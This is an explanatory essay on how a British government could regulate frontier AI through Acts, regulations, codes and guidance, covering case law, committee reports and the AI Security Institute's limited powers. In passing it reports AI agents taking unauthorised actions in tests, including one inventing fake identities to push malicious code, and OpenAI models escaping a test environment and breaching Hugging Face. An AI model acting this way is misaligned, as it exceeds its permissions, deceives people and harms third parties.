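# Legislating for AI: choosing between Acts of Parliament, regulations and guidance, and in what order

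## Acts, regulations, codes and guidance: who makes them and what they can do

A British government can use several instruments to turn its aims for AI into binding rules or advice for companies. Roughly in descending order of legal force, these are an Act of Parliament, regulations that a minister makes under an Act, a statutory code of practice, guidance, and voluntary agreements with companies. An Act can create almost any duty or penalty, but it must compete with many other bills for parliamentary time. A ministry can publish guidance within days, but a firm does not break the law simply by ignoring it.

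For most uses of AI, British ministers have relied on existing laws and regulators. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes this as a "context-based" approach, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own field. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that responsibility is spread across many regulators, with no single body to coordinate them. Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. A government that wants binding rules for the developers of these models therefore has to choose which legal instrument to use for nearly all of them.

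### Acts of Parliament

An Act is primary legislation, meaning law that the legislature itself passes. Until it passes, the text is a bill. Ministers settle the policy of a government bill, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, a group of specialist government lawyers in the Cabinet Office, writes it, as Elizabeth Gardiner of that office explained in evidence that the UK Parliament published. A bill can start in either the House of Commons or the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Bill stages* and the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* give the same sequence:

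1. First reading: a minister formally presents the bill, without debate.
2. Second reading: the House debates the bill's general principles.
3. Committee stage: members go through the text and propose amendments.
4. Report stage: the House considers further amendments.
5. Third reading: the House decides whether to agree the bill as a whole.
6. The other House takes the bill through the same five stages.
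7. The two Houses settle any differences over amendments.
8. Royal Assent: the monarch's formal agreement turns the bill into an Act.

In an emergency, Parliament can do all this in days, as it did with the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. A substantial non-emergency bill takes far longer. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services, in November 2025. The Commons was still considering Lords amendments to it on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

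Some provisions of an Act take effect at Royal Assent and others on a date that the Act fixes, as the Open University's *Third reading* notes. Often the Act leaves the date to a minister, who brings provisions into force later by a commencement order, usually without a vote in Parliament. A company may therefore read a new duty in an Act long before anyone can enforce it.

An Act is the hardest instrument to undo. Under parliamentary sovereignty, British courts cannot usually strike one down, and changing it normally takes another Act. The exception is a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers amend or repeal Acts by regulations.

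### Regulations

Regulations are secondary legislation. They are binding rules that someone other than Parliament can make only if an Act gives them the power. Ministers make most regulations, usually as statutory instruments. The Act that grants the power is called the parent Act, and it sets both the scope of the regulations and the procedure for making them, as UK Parliament's *Statutory Instruments* explains.

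The Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, explains in *Delegated Legislation* that Parliament grants such delegated powers because it lacks the time and capacity to write technical detail at the volume and pace modern government needs. The House of Lords Constitution Committee also accepts the practice, but in UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* it described the choice of which powers to delegate as increasingly contentious. The sharpest disputes concern skeleton bills, which leave most of their policy to later regulations.

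Two procedures account for nearly all the instruments that Parliament examines.

Under the negative procedure, the minister normally signs the regulations and then formally presents, or "lays", them before Parliament. They stand unless either House votes to reject them within 40 days. By convention, they take effect at least 21 days after being laid. Any MP may table a motion to reject them, but the government need not find time to debate it. Between two thirds and three quarters of instruments take this route; the Hansard Society and the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* give different figures.

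Under the affirmative procedure, the Commons and usually the Lords must vote to approve the regulations. In the Commons, a temporary committee of 16 to 18 MPs, generally not experts in the subject, debates the draft for up to 90 minutes, and the whole House votes later without further debate. This process normally takes four to six weeks, according to the Hansard Society. In an urgent version, which ministers used for the coronavirus lockdowns, the rules take effect as soon as the minister signs them, and Parliament then has 28 or 40 days to approve them.

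These periods cover only the time in Parliament. Drafting comes first, often with a public consultation, and together they can easily take longer than the parliamentary stages.

Under both procedures Parliament can almost never amend an instrument, so it must accept or reject the whole text, and it almost always accepts. The two Houses rejected 16 instruments between 1950 and June 2022, and the Commons rejected none after 1979. In 2015 the Lords declined to approve regulations that would have changed tax credits, a form of income support, and the refusal caused a constitutional row. The Institute for Government cites the episode as a case of ministers attempting a significant policy change through powers that may have been meant for uncontroversial changes.

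The courts are a more practical check. Parliamentary sovereignty does not protect regulations, because ministers make them, and a judge can quash any that go beyond the parent Act. A developer could therefore challenge an AI regulation in court, though it usually could not challenge the same words in an Act. Ministers can change regulations by making new ones under the same power, which is the main attraction of using them for a technology whose capabilities shift within months.

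### Codes, guidance and voluntary commitments

A statutory code of practice sits between law and advice. A regulator or minister issues it under an Act, which sets its legal weight. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, courts must take the Information Commissioner's code on children's privacy into account where it is relevant. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives codes more weight. An internet company that adopts the measures in a code from Ofcom, the communications regulator, is treated as having complied with the relevant duty. The company may use another method but must then show that it works. Both Acts give Parliament 40 days to reject a code. Producing a code can take more than a year. Ofcom's first codes under the 2023 Act took effect in March 2025, nearly seventeen months after Royal Assent. The issuing body can revise its code by repeating the process, and a court can quash a code that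 departs from its Act.

Any ministry or regulator can issue guidance without an Act or a vote. It can set out its reading of existing law or its view of good conduct, and can rewrite or withdraw the guidance at any time. Guidance can influence how a regulator uses its powers, but it cannot by itself create a legal duty. A court can declare guidance unlawful if following it would lead people to break the law.

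Voluntary commitments depend on a company's consent. They can be ready as soon as the two sides agree, and they can address matters that no statute yet covers. Parliament has no part in them, and courts usually cannot enforce them if the company changes its mind.

The UK government's *Legislative Reform Orders* (2023) is a guide to a special kind of order that can amend Acts. It tells policy officials who want to use one to show first that they have considered powers under an existing Act, improved guidance and other routes outside legislation.

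### Frontier models and the AI Security Institute

The hardest of these choices concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology or run a series of tasks on a computer, so a rule for one use or industry covers only part of what it does. At the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, governments used a definition covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. That was adequate for a summit declaration but would be awkward in a statute, because the standard changes with every release and a company needs to know beforehand whether a duty applies to it. Drafters have often used a compute threshold instead, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point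 operations (single arithmetic steps).

In Britain the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests these models. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), tasked it with evaluating advanced AI systems, doing safety research and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The department also wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists.

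When AISI tested AI agents in July 2026, it could report its findings and discuss them with the developers, but it could not order the developers to change, delay or withdraw a model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported 122 runs in which agents, meaning models that act on computers by themselves, attempted cybersecurity tasks. In 10 of the runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented online identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, but it failed. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use.

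Regulators such as Ofcom can demand information and impose fines because an Act gives them those powers. AISI has no legal power even to see a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how AISI lost access to new models in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Naming AISI in an Act would not necessarily solve this. An earlier government plan, summarised in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, would have put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Parliament would have to grant a right to demand models in a separate, express provision.

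### One duty on three rungs

Take a duty to report serious incidents, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The wording below is illustrative. As a clause in a bill, the duty might run:

> A developer of a frontier model must notify the Secretary of State of any serious incident within the period that regulations specify. The Secretary of State may impose a penalty on a developer that fails to do so.

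Regulations under that clause could then supply the detail:

> "Serious incident" includes an event in which a model, during training, testing or use, enters a computer system without the owner's permission. The notification period is 72 hours from when the developer learns of the event.

And a ministry with no Act behind it could publish this as guidance:

> Developers should tell AISI about serious incidents and near misses as soon as they can.

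Only the clause creates the duty and the penalty. The regulations determine how widely the duty applies, and they have no force without the clause. If Parliament later gave AISI or a regulator the power to issue a statutory code, the code could list what a good report contains and give developers a recognised way to comply. The guidance could be published immediately and could cover more than the clause and regulations, including near misses, but a developer that wanted to hide something embarrassing could ignore it without penalty.

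Whether an incident is defined in an Act or in regulations affects how quickly the definition can be changed. California already has a reporting duty, but officials there concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants such duties to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use. If a British Act defined incidents too narrowly, widening the definition would normally take a second Act. If the definition were in regulations, a minister could lay new ones and have them approved in four to six weeks. But a minister could also narrow the definition just as quickly, under light scrutiny, which is a reason to keep at least its core in the Act.

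British ministers have begun to take this approach to cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that on 19 October 2026 they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that government could learn how AI-related incidents happen, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

### Equivalents in the European Union and the United States

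An EU "regulation", such as the AI Act, is the counterpart of a British Act of Parliament rather than of British regulations. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt it together, and it applies directly in every member state. A regulation can empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt delegated acts and implementing acts. Delegated acts supplement or amend the regulation's less essential parts, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use one to change the compute threshold for the most powerful models. Implementing acts set uniform details and are overseen by a committee of national officials. The Commission also issues guidelines, which explain how it interprets the law but do not bind the courts.

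In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes and the President normally signs them, while each state legislature passes state laws. A federal agency can write binding rules where a statute authorises it, usually after publishing a draft for comment, and courts can set those rules aside. An executive order is the President's instruction to the federal government. It can reach private companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives, and the next President can revoke it. Much American activity on AI has less legal force than any of these. In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and within days three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

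A government legislating for AI might want several measures, among them access for testers, incident reports and a power to halt a release. It has to decide whether each one belongs in an Act, regulations, a code or guidance, and in what order to introduce them. A measure that needs an Act will bind nobody until the legislature finds time to pass it.

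## Deciding which AI measures need an Act

A ministry can sort its AI proposals by asking the same few questions about each one. Government lawyers use a more detailed version, but these questions give the right answer for most measures.

1. Ask what would happen if a company refused to cooperate. If the answer is "nothing", the measure needs no new legal power, and ministers can use guidance or a voluntary agreement.
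2. Otherwise, check whether the measure would do any of six things: compel someone to act or to stop acting, punish them, charge them a fee, create a public body with legal powers, let officials enter premises or seize property, or override existing law. Each of these needs authority from an Act.
3. Look for an existing Act that gives a minister or regulator a power wide enough for the measure. If there is one, the minister can make regulations under it, or the regulator can simply use the power it has.
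4. If there is none, the measure needs new primary legislation. This does not have to be an Act about AI, since a clause in a bill on a related subject has the same force.

The limits behind the second step are centuries old. In the *Case of Proclamations* in 1610, the judges decided that the King could not create a new offence by announcing it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from raising money without Parliament's consent. In *Entick v Carrington* in 1765, a court held the King's messengers liable for breaking into a writer's house and taking his papers on a minister's warrant, because no law allowed such a warrant. If an AISI official went to a data centre today and asked for a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, the company could refuse because no law gives the official the power to take them.

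Outside these limits, ministers can do much of what a private organisation can do, such as hire researchers, publish advice and sign agreements. The government was therefore able to set up AISI without an Act, though the institute has had to rely on developers' consent ever since.

Measures that relax the law can also need an Act, because a regulator cannot lift a rule that Parliament made unless an Act allows it. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the government described a bill that would create "cross-economy sandboxing powers" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A sandbox lets a firm test a new product under supervision, often with some of the usual rules lifted.

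### Why courts strike down regulations

The third step is harder than it looks, because a court may decide that a power that seems wide enough does not cover the regulations made under it. Parliament decides how much of its lawmaking power to delegate to a minister. Judges quash regulations that fall outside the parent Act, because ministers could otherwise legislate on anything.

*R (Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016) shows how closely courts read the wording of a power to amend an Act. An Act of 2012 listed the kinds of legal case for which people could get legal aid, and let the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, change the list. The minister tried to use this power to exclude most people who had not lived lawfully in Britain for twelve months. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a power to choose between kinds of case did not include a power to choose between kinds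 of people. The judges also said that they would read a power to amend an Act narrowly if the scope of the power was in doubt.

Courts are stricter still when regulations restrict basic rights. *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) concerned fees for taking an employer to a tribunal. An Act plainly allowed the Lord Chancellor to charge fees, but he set them as high as £1,200, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds and stayed low. The Supreme Court quashed the fees because they kept people out of court in practice, and nothing in the Act clearly allowed that. The government had to refund what it had collected. Lord Hoffmann had said in an earlier case, *Simms*: "Fundamental rights cannot be overridden by general or ambiguous words." MPs might otherwise pass vague wording without noticing what it permits.

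Several proposed measures for frontier AI affect rights of this kind. A power to copy a model's weights interferes with property and confidential information, and a ban on publishing a model may restrict free expression. A duty to report incidents could force a company to hand over evidence of its own offence, which the common law protects it from having to do. A minister who wants any of these measures should ask Parliament for it in plain terms rather than rely on a general power to make safety regulations.

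Foreign companies raise a similar problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. British courts presume that an Act does not apply abroad unless Parliament has shown that it should. The Supreme Court decided in a 2021 case about the American engineering company KBR that the Serious Fraud Office could not use a general power to demand documents to obtain papers that a foreign company held overseas. An access power for AISI that did not mention foreign developers could fail in the same way against the companies that develop most of the leading models.

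### Existing powers and their limits

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told a UK parliamentary committee that AI is regulated in Britain "but only incidentally and not well". He said that very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI. The laws that do apply to AI have other purposes, which determine their limits.

Data protection law reaches furthest into the development of models. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO's remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, from training a model to the apps people download. The ICO can demand information, order a company to stop processing data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since Parliament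 changed the law in 2025, ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement in an automated decision. But none of this applies without personal data, so a model that gives someone working instructions for a pathogen may raise no data protection question. Enforcement against foreign companies can also be slow. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million in May 2022, and the two sides were still disputing whether British law applied when a tribunal ruled for the ICO in October 2025.

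The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom impose heavier penalties, but over a narrower field. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service in Britain. As Parliament passed it, the Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites. A chatbot inside a social network therefore comes under the Act, while one that works alone and does not search the web may not. Ministers can make regulations to add to the Act's priority offences, the crimes that platforms must work hardest to keep off their services. They could not use that power to require safety tests in a developer's laboratory, because the Act deals with what people encounter online.

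Ofcom, the ICO and the equality regulator have no power to refuse or pre-approve new AI products, Computer Weekly reported from their evidence to the human rights committee. They therefore cannot stop a dangerous model from reaching the market.

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that set safety requirements for products, give inspectors powers and create offences. The Act defines a product as a tangible item, so regulations could cover the AI inside a toy or a household robot but not a frontier model that customers use over the internet. A minister who tried to stretch the definition would probably lose in court, as the Lord Chancellor did over legal aid. Medicines and medical devices have their own legislation, which does cover software with a medical purpose.

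The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. They also cover cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces. A developer may fall under them as a cloud provider, but not simply because it trains frontier models. The regulations also show the risk of relying on powers granted for another purpose. Ministers made them under the Act that gave effect to EU law in Britain, and lost that power when Britain left the EU. Any substantial update now needs an Act, which is one reason for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling MPs that the government had brought data centres into the bill because of the cyber risks they face. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign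 AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government also tabled a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

Investment and export controls work only when something changes hands. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a purchase of a company or of valuable technology. They first used the Act to stop a deal outright in 2022, when the University of Manchester planned to license vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If a developer trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally, there is no deal to block. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict transfers of technology abroad, but an order may interfere only as far as necessary with the freedom to make information generally available to the public. Developers that publish their models' weights could rely on this protection. Export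 controls are also more useful to the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are, than to a country that mostly imports its models.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an event threatens serious harm to people in Britain and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use this power even for the coronavirus pandemic, and instead used public health legislation and a new Act.

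A power is also of little use to a regulator that does not understand the technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many regulators lack powers, resources and technical expertise in AI. The previous government had agreed to look for missing powers. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a committee of MPs welcomed its plan for a "regulatory gap analysis" but worried about how the 2024 general election would affect the timetable for any legislation the analysis showed was needed.

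### Ten gaps in the oversight of frontier AI

In October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on AI. At its first hearing it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (see the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later, on 18 November, the committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

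The table applies the test to each of the gaps the committee identified, which are listed in the first column. In the other columns, "(C)" marks a view the committee expressed, and everything else follows from the test.

| Gap | What guidance or agreement could do | What regulations or existing powers could do now | What needs an Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Publish risk thresholds; government, accountable to Parliament, should decide them (C) | Add offences to the Online Safety Act's priority list | Thresholds that bind developers |
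| 2. No statutory power of access to models | Agree access with developers, without any guarantee of it (C) | Let the ICO inspect the processing of personal data | A legal right for AISI or a regulator to test models (C) |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Publish standards for auditors; encourage voluntary audits | Require checks on AI inside physical products | Compulsory audits, with access for the auditors |
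| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Describe good practice | Very little, except where personal data are involved | Containment duties and inspections |
| 5. No safety evidence before release | Publish a template for safety reports | Require evidence for physical products that contain AI | A duty to submit evidence before release |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Invite reports, without any guarantee of disclosure (C) | Use existing duties on data breaches and essential services | A reporting duty on developers (C), with penalties |
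| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Agree in advance when a developer will pause, without any guarantee that it will (C) | Stop unlawful use of personal data; make temporary emergency regulations | A standing power to restrict or halt a model (C) |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Advise developers to release in stages | Control some transfers abroad | Approval before a developer publishes weights |
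| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Explain how current law applies | Very little | New rights to sue; a duty to prevent harm (C) |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Set up a confidential channel | Name an official recipient for disclosures; protect more kinds of worker | New kinds of protected concern; new penalties for retaliation |

Ministers could not fully close any of the ten gaps by regulations, and could make real progress on only one, the protection of whistleblowers. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, and protection is easier to get if they report to a recipient that ministers have named in an order. A new order could name the minister responsible for AISI as the recipient for concerns about frontier models. The Act also lets ministers extend protection to other kinds of worker, which might help independent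 contractors who test models. Neither change would do much for staff in California, since British employment law mostly protects people who work in Britain. Either change could matter at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

An existing duty to report incidents can fall on the wrong company. If a model broke into another firm's systems and took personal data, data protection law could require the victim to tell the ICO within 72 hours. The model's developer would not have a matching duty merely because its model had done it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether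 the government was considering new statutory requirements. On the test above, a general reporting duty on developers would need an Act.

A power to halt deployment is the clearest case for an Act, because it compels a company to stop, probably at great cost, and needs a penalty to be credible. A court would also expect the Act to specify who may give the order, on what evidence, and how the company can challenge it. Data protection orders and emergency regulations are poor substitutes, because the orders depend on personal data and the regulations on a crisis that has begun or is imminent. Even a well-drafted power might be very hard to enforce against training in another country, though it could end a foreign model's availability in Britain.

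A power to halt a model comes too late for open-weight models, because anyone can download the published weights and nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards have to apply before publication, so guidance is weakest for these models, where mistakes are hardest to correct. The committee pointed out that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more of them. An Act could require approval for publication in Britain and put duties on British companies that host or sell the models, but it could not stop developers in China from publishing them.

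Ministers could start defining acceptable risk now. A published threshold, for example for how much help a model may give to someone making a biological weapon, needs no legal power until a penalty or a ban depends on it. Publishing it early would also give Parliament something concrete to examine when a bill arrives. Closing the gaps in verification and safety evidence depends heavily on access, because an auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to show can do little more than check the developer's own account.

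The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not think filling the gaps one at a time would be enough. It proposed five approaches, all of which it thought might be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Only the convention could begin without an Act, because ministers can negotiate and sign treaties on their own authority, but it would need domestic legislation before it could bind companies. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

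### The case for a dedicated Act and a new regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had gone further two months earlier. It looked at AI across the whole economy, including recruitment, policing and welfare, and concluded that piecemeal changes to existing law would not protect people. The main recommendation in its report of 14 September 2026 was a dedicated AI bill. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 recommendations in total.

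Much of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' case concerns who is responsible for AI systems. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee reports that British laws apply to AI mainly when someone puts a system to use, so they burden users more than designers. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to their customers. An employer that buys a recruitment tool may be held responsible for the tool's discrimination without being able to see how it works. An applicant the tool rejects may never learn that a machine was involved, and so may have no basis for complaining to a regulator.

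The committee wants a bill that would sort AI systems by risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. They would also have to disclose when and how they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. The bill would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, and a public consultation would settle the list. Rijo reports that the committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape human control. All these measures compel or forbid something, and no existing Act comes close to covering them all.

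Only some parts of the committee's proposed regulator would need an Act. It would be an independent statutory body that receives complaints, monitors harms, issues codes of practice and punishes companies. Ministers could create an office to receive complaints and coordinate existing regulators without legislation, much as they created AISI, but guaranteed independence and the power to impose sanctions would need an Act. Computer Weekly reported that Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, saying that both can do enormous good and enormous damage and that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. The comparison is fair for a model with a defined purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because a medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and nobody can list in advance everything a frontier model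 will be used for.

Ministers still start from the opposite position. Two weeks after the report came out, Lord Wood of Anfield told the Lords that Britain was committed to an approach in which existing regulators oversee "most AI systems" at the point of use, with "targeted action where required". His answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was to a question about international cooperation and not to the committee, but it repeated what the government had said in the Lords in June. The approach has advantages. The same model can be harmless in a games company and dangerous in a hospital, and a health regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI regulator would. The approach also saves parliamentary time, since the regulators already have their powers.

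Critics answer that some problems are easier to fix in the model than in each of its uses. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, gives the example of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. A single regulator could ask the frontier companies to deal with it once. Otherwise, several regulators may each write rules for businesses that bought the model and cannot change how it works. On this view, an Act aimed at developers could reduce the total amount of regulation.

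The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Regulation at the point of use is a reasonable default for a recruitment tool or a medical scanner, and the government's word "most" leaves room for exceptions. But point-of-use regulation does little about the gaps in how frontier developers are regulated before release, such as access, containment and safety evidence, because the AI may not yet have a use that an existing regulator could oversee. For those gaps, the choice is between an Act and continuing to rely on the developers' goodwill.

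The government's formal reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November 2026. It had not appeared by 17 November, when the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained to the Prime Minister.

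## Starting with guidance and voluntary testing

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government, led by Rishi Sunak, decided to begin regulating AI without a new Act. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), listed five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, with the powers and budgets they already had.

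Ministers argued that rigid new rules could hold back AI companies and make it harder for government to respond as the technology changed. They wanted more evidence before choosing any statutory measure. They also cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who had warned that regulating AI too early could stifle innovation. Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that Vallance, now a peer, chairs the AI Taskforce that reports to the current Prime Minister.

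The white paper left one piece of legislation for later, a legal duty for regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. Some regulators had told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles at all. The government expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop the idea if the principles worked without it. It set no end date for the trial.

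### The 2024 response and the fate of the duty

The government received 409 written responses to the white paper and replied in February 2024. Most respondents favoured the duty, according to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), though nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted further statutory measures. Ministers kept the duty under review and asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April.

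On the most capable general-purpose models, ministers went further than they had a year earlier. They accepted that companies racing to release better models might not always act in the public interest, and that voluntary arrangements would be harder to run if more companies joined the race. Every country would eventually have to legislate, they wrote, but binding rules that came too soon could miss the real risks or quickly go out of date. They would consider legislation if:

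- existing measures were no longer adequate and a targeted remedy was available;
- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks; and
- binding rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

One voluntary scheme had failed by then. The Intellectual Property Office had brought AI developers and copyright owners together to write a code on using creative work to train models, and the government reported in the same response that they could not agree on one.

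The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) collected the AI plans that thirteen regulators had published by 1 May 2024. They included the Bank of England, Ofcom, the ICO, the nuclear regulator and Ofsted, which inspects schools. Each regulator described the AI risks in its field, its expertise and what it planned to do in the coming year. The plans placed no new duties on companies. The government had set aside £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and tools, which would be less than £800,000 each if split equally among the thirteen.

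Labour won the general election that July and kept the regulator-led approach. But whereas the Conservatives had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, Labour's action plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote AI innovation, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* explains. In January 2026 the technology secretary wrote to 19 regulators asking for plans to enable safe innovation with AI, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament.

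In April 2026, ministers used secondary legislation to commission guidance, laying regulations that require the ICO to produce a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told MPs in a letter that the code would be non-binding and that the ICO would have discretion over its content, because the technology changes so fast (summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026).

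The duty to have regard to the five principles never became law. In the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, more than three years after the white paper, one peer was still asking for "a relatively short piece of legislation" to create it, according to Parallel Parliament. Labour had meanwhile promised a separate bill for frontier developers and postponed it. The previous government had said it would drop the duty if the principles worked well enough without one, but the Labour government never published a finding that they did.

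### What a duty to "have regard" does

A duty to have regard requires a public body to consider something properly before it decides, but leaves the decision to that body. Courts can enforce the duty. Under the Equality Act 2010, for example, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court over its use of live facial recognition in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the force, partly because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. That failure breached the duty whether or not the software was biased.

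A similar duty covering the white paper's principles would have let someone challenge a regulator that had ignored AI safety altogether, but not one that had considered it seriously and decided to do nothing.

When Parliament requires a body to consider guidance, the body may depart from it for good reasons. In *Munjaz* (2005), a high-security hospital gave secluded patients fewer medical reviews than a national code advised. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the hospital needed cogent reasons for departing from the code, and that it had them.

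A public body can also be held to its own guidance, even if no Act mentions that guidance. In *Mandalia* (2015), Home Office instructions told officials to ask visa applicants for missing bank statements. Officials refused a student's application without asking for the missing statements, and the Supreme Court ruled the refusal unlawful, because people are entitled to have an authority follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. If the ICO promised in guidance to warn developers before fining them, a developer fined without a warning could use the same argument. A public body must still listen to anyone who gives it a reason to make an exception to its guidance.

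These rules apply to public bodies because those bodies use public powers. A private company can disagree with the same guidance and do something else, and it takes a legal risk only where some other law already covers its conduct. For example, a company that ignores the ICO's guidance on personal data may well break data protection law, and a judge in a negligence case may treat well-known guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But no British law requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, so ignoring guidance on such tests would usually break no law.

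The duty proposed in 2023 would have changed little for frontier developers even if Parliament had enacted it. It would have applied to regulators, and none of them oversees the training or release of frontier models.

### The Seoul commitments

For these models, the government relied on promises from the developers. The most detailed are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the number later rose to twenty. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable and to explain how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each was to publish a safety framework setting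 this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

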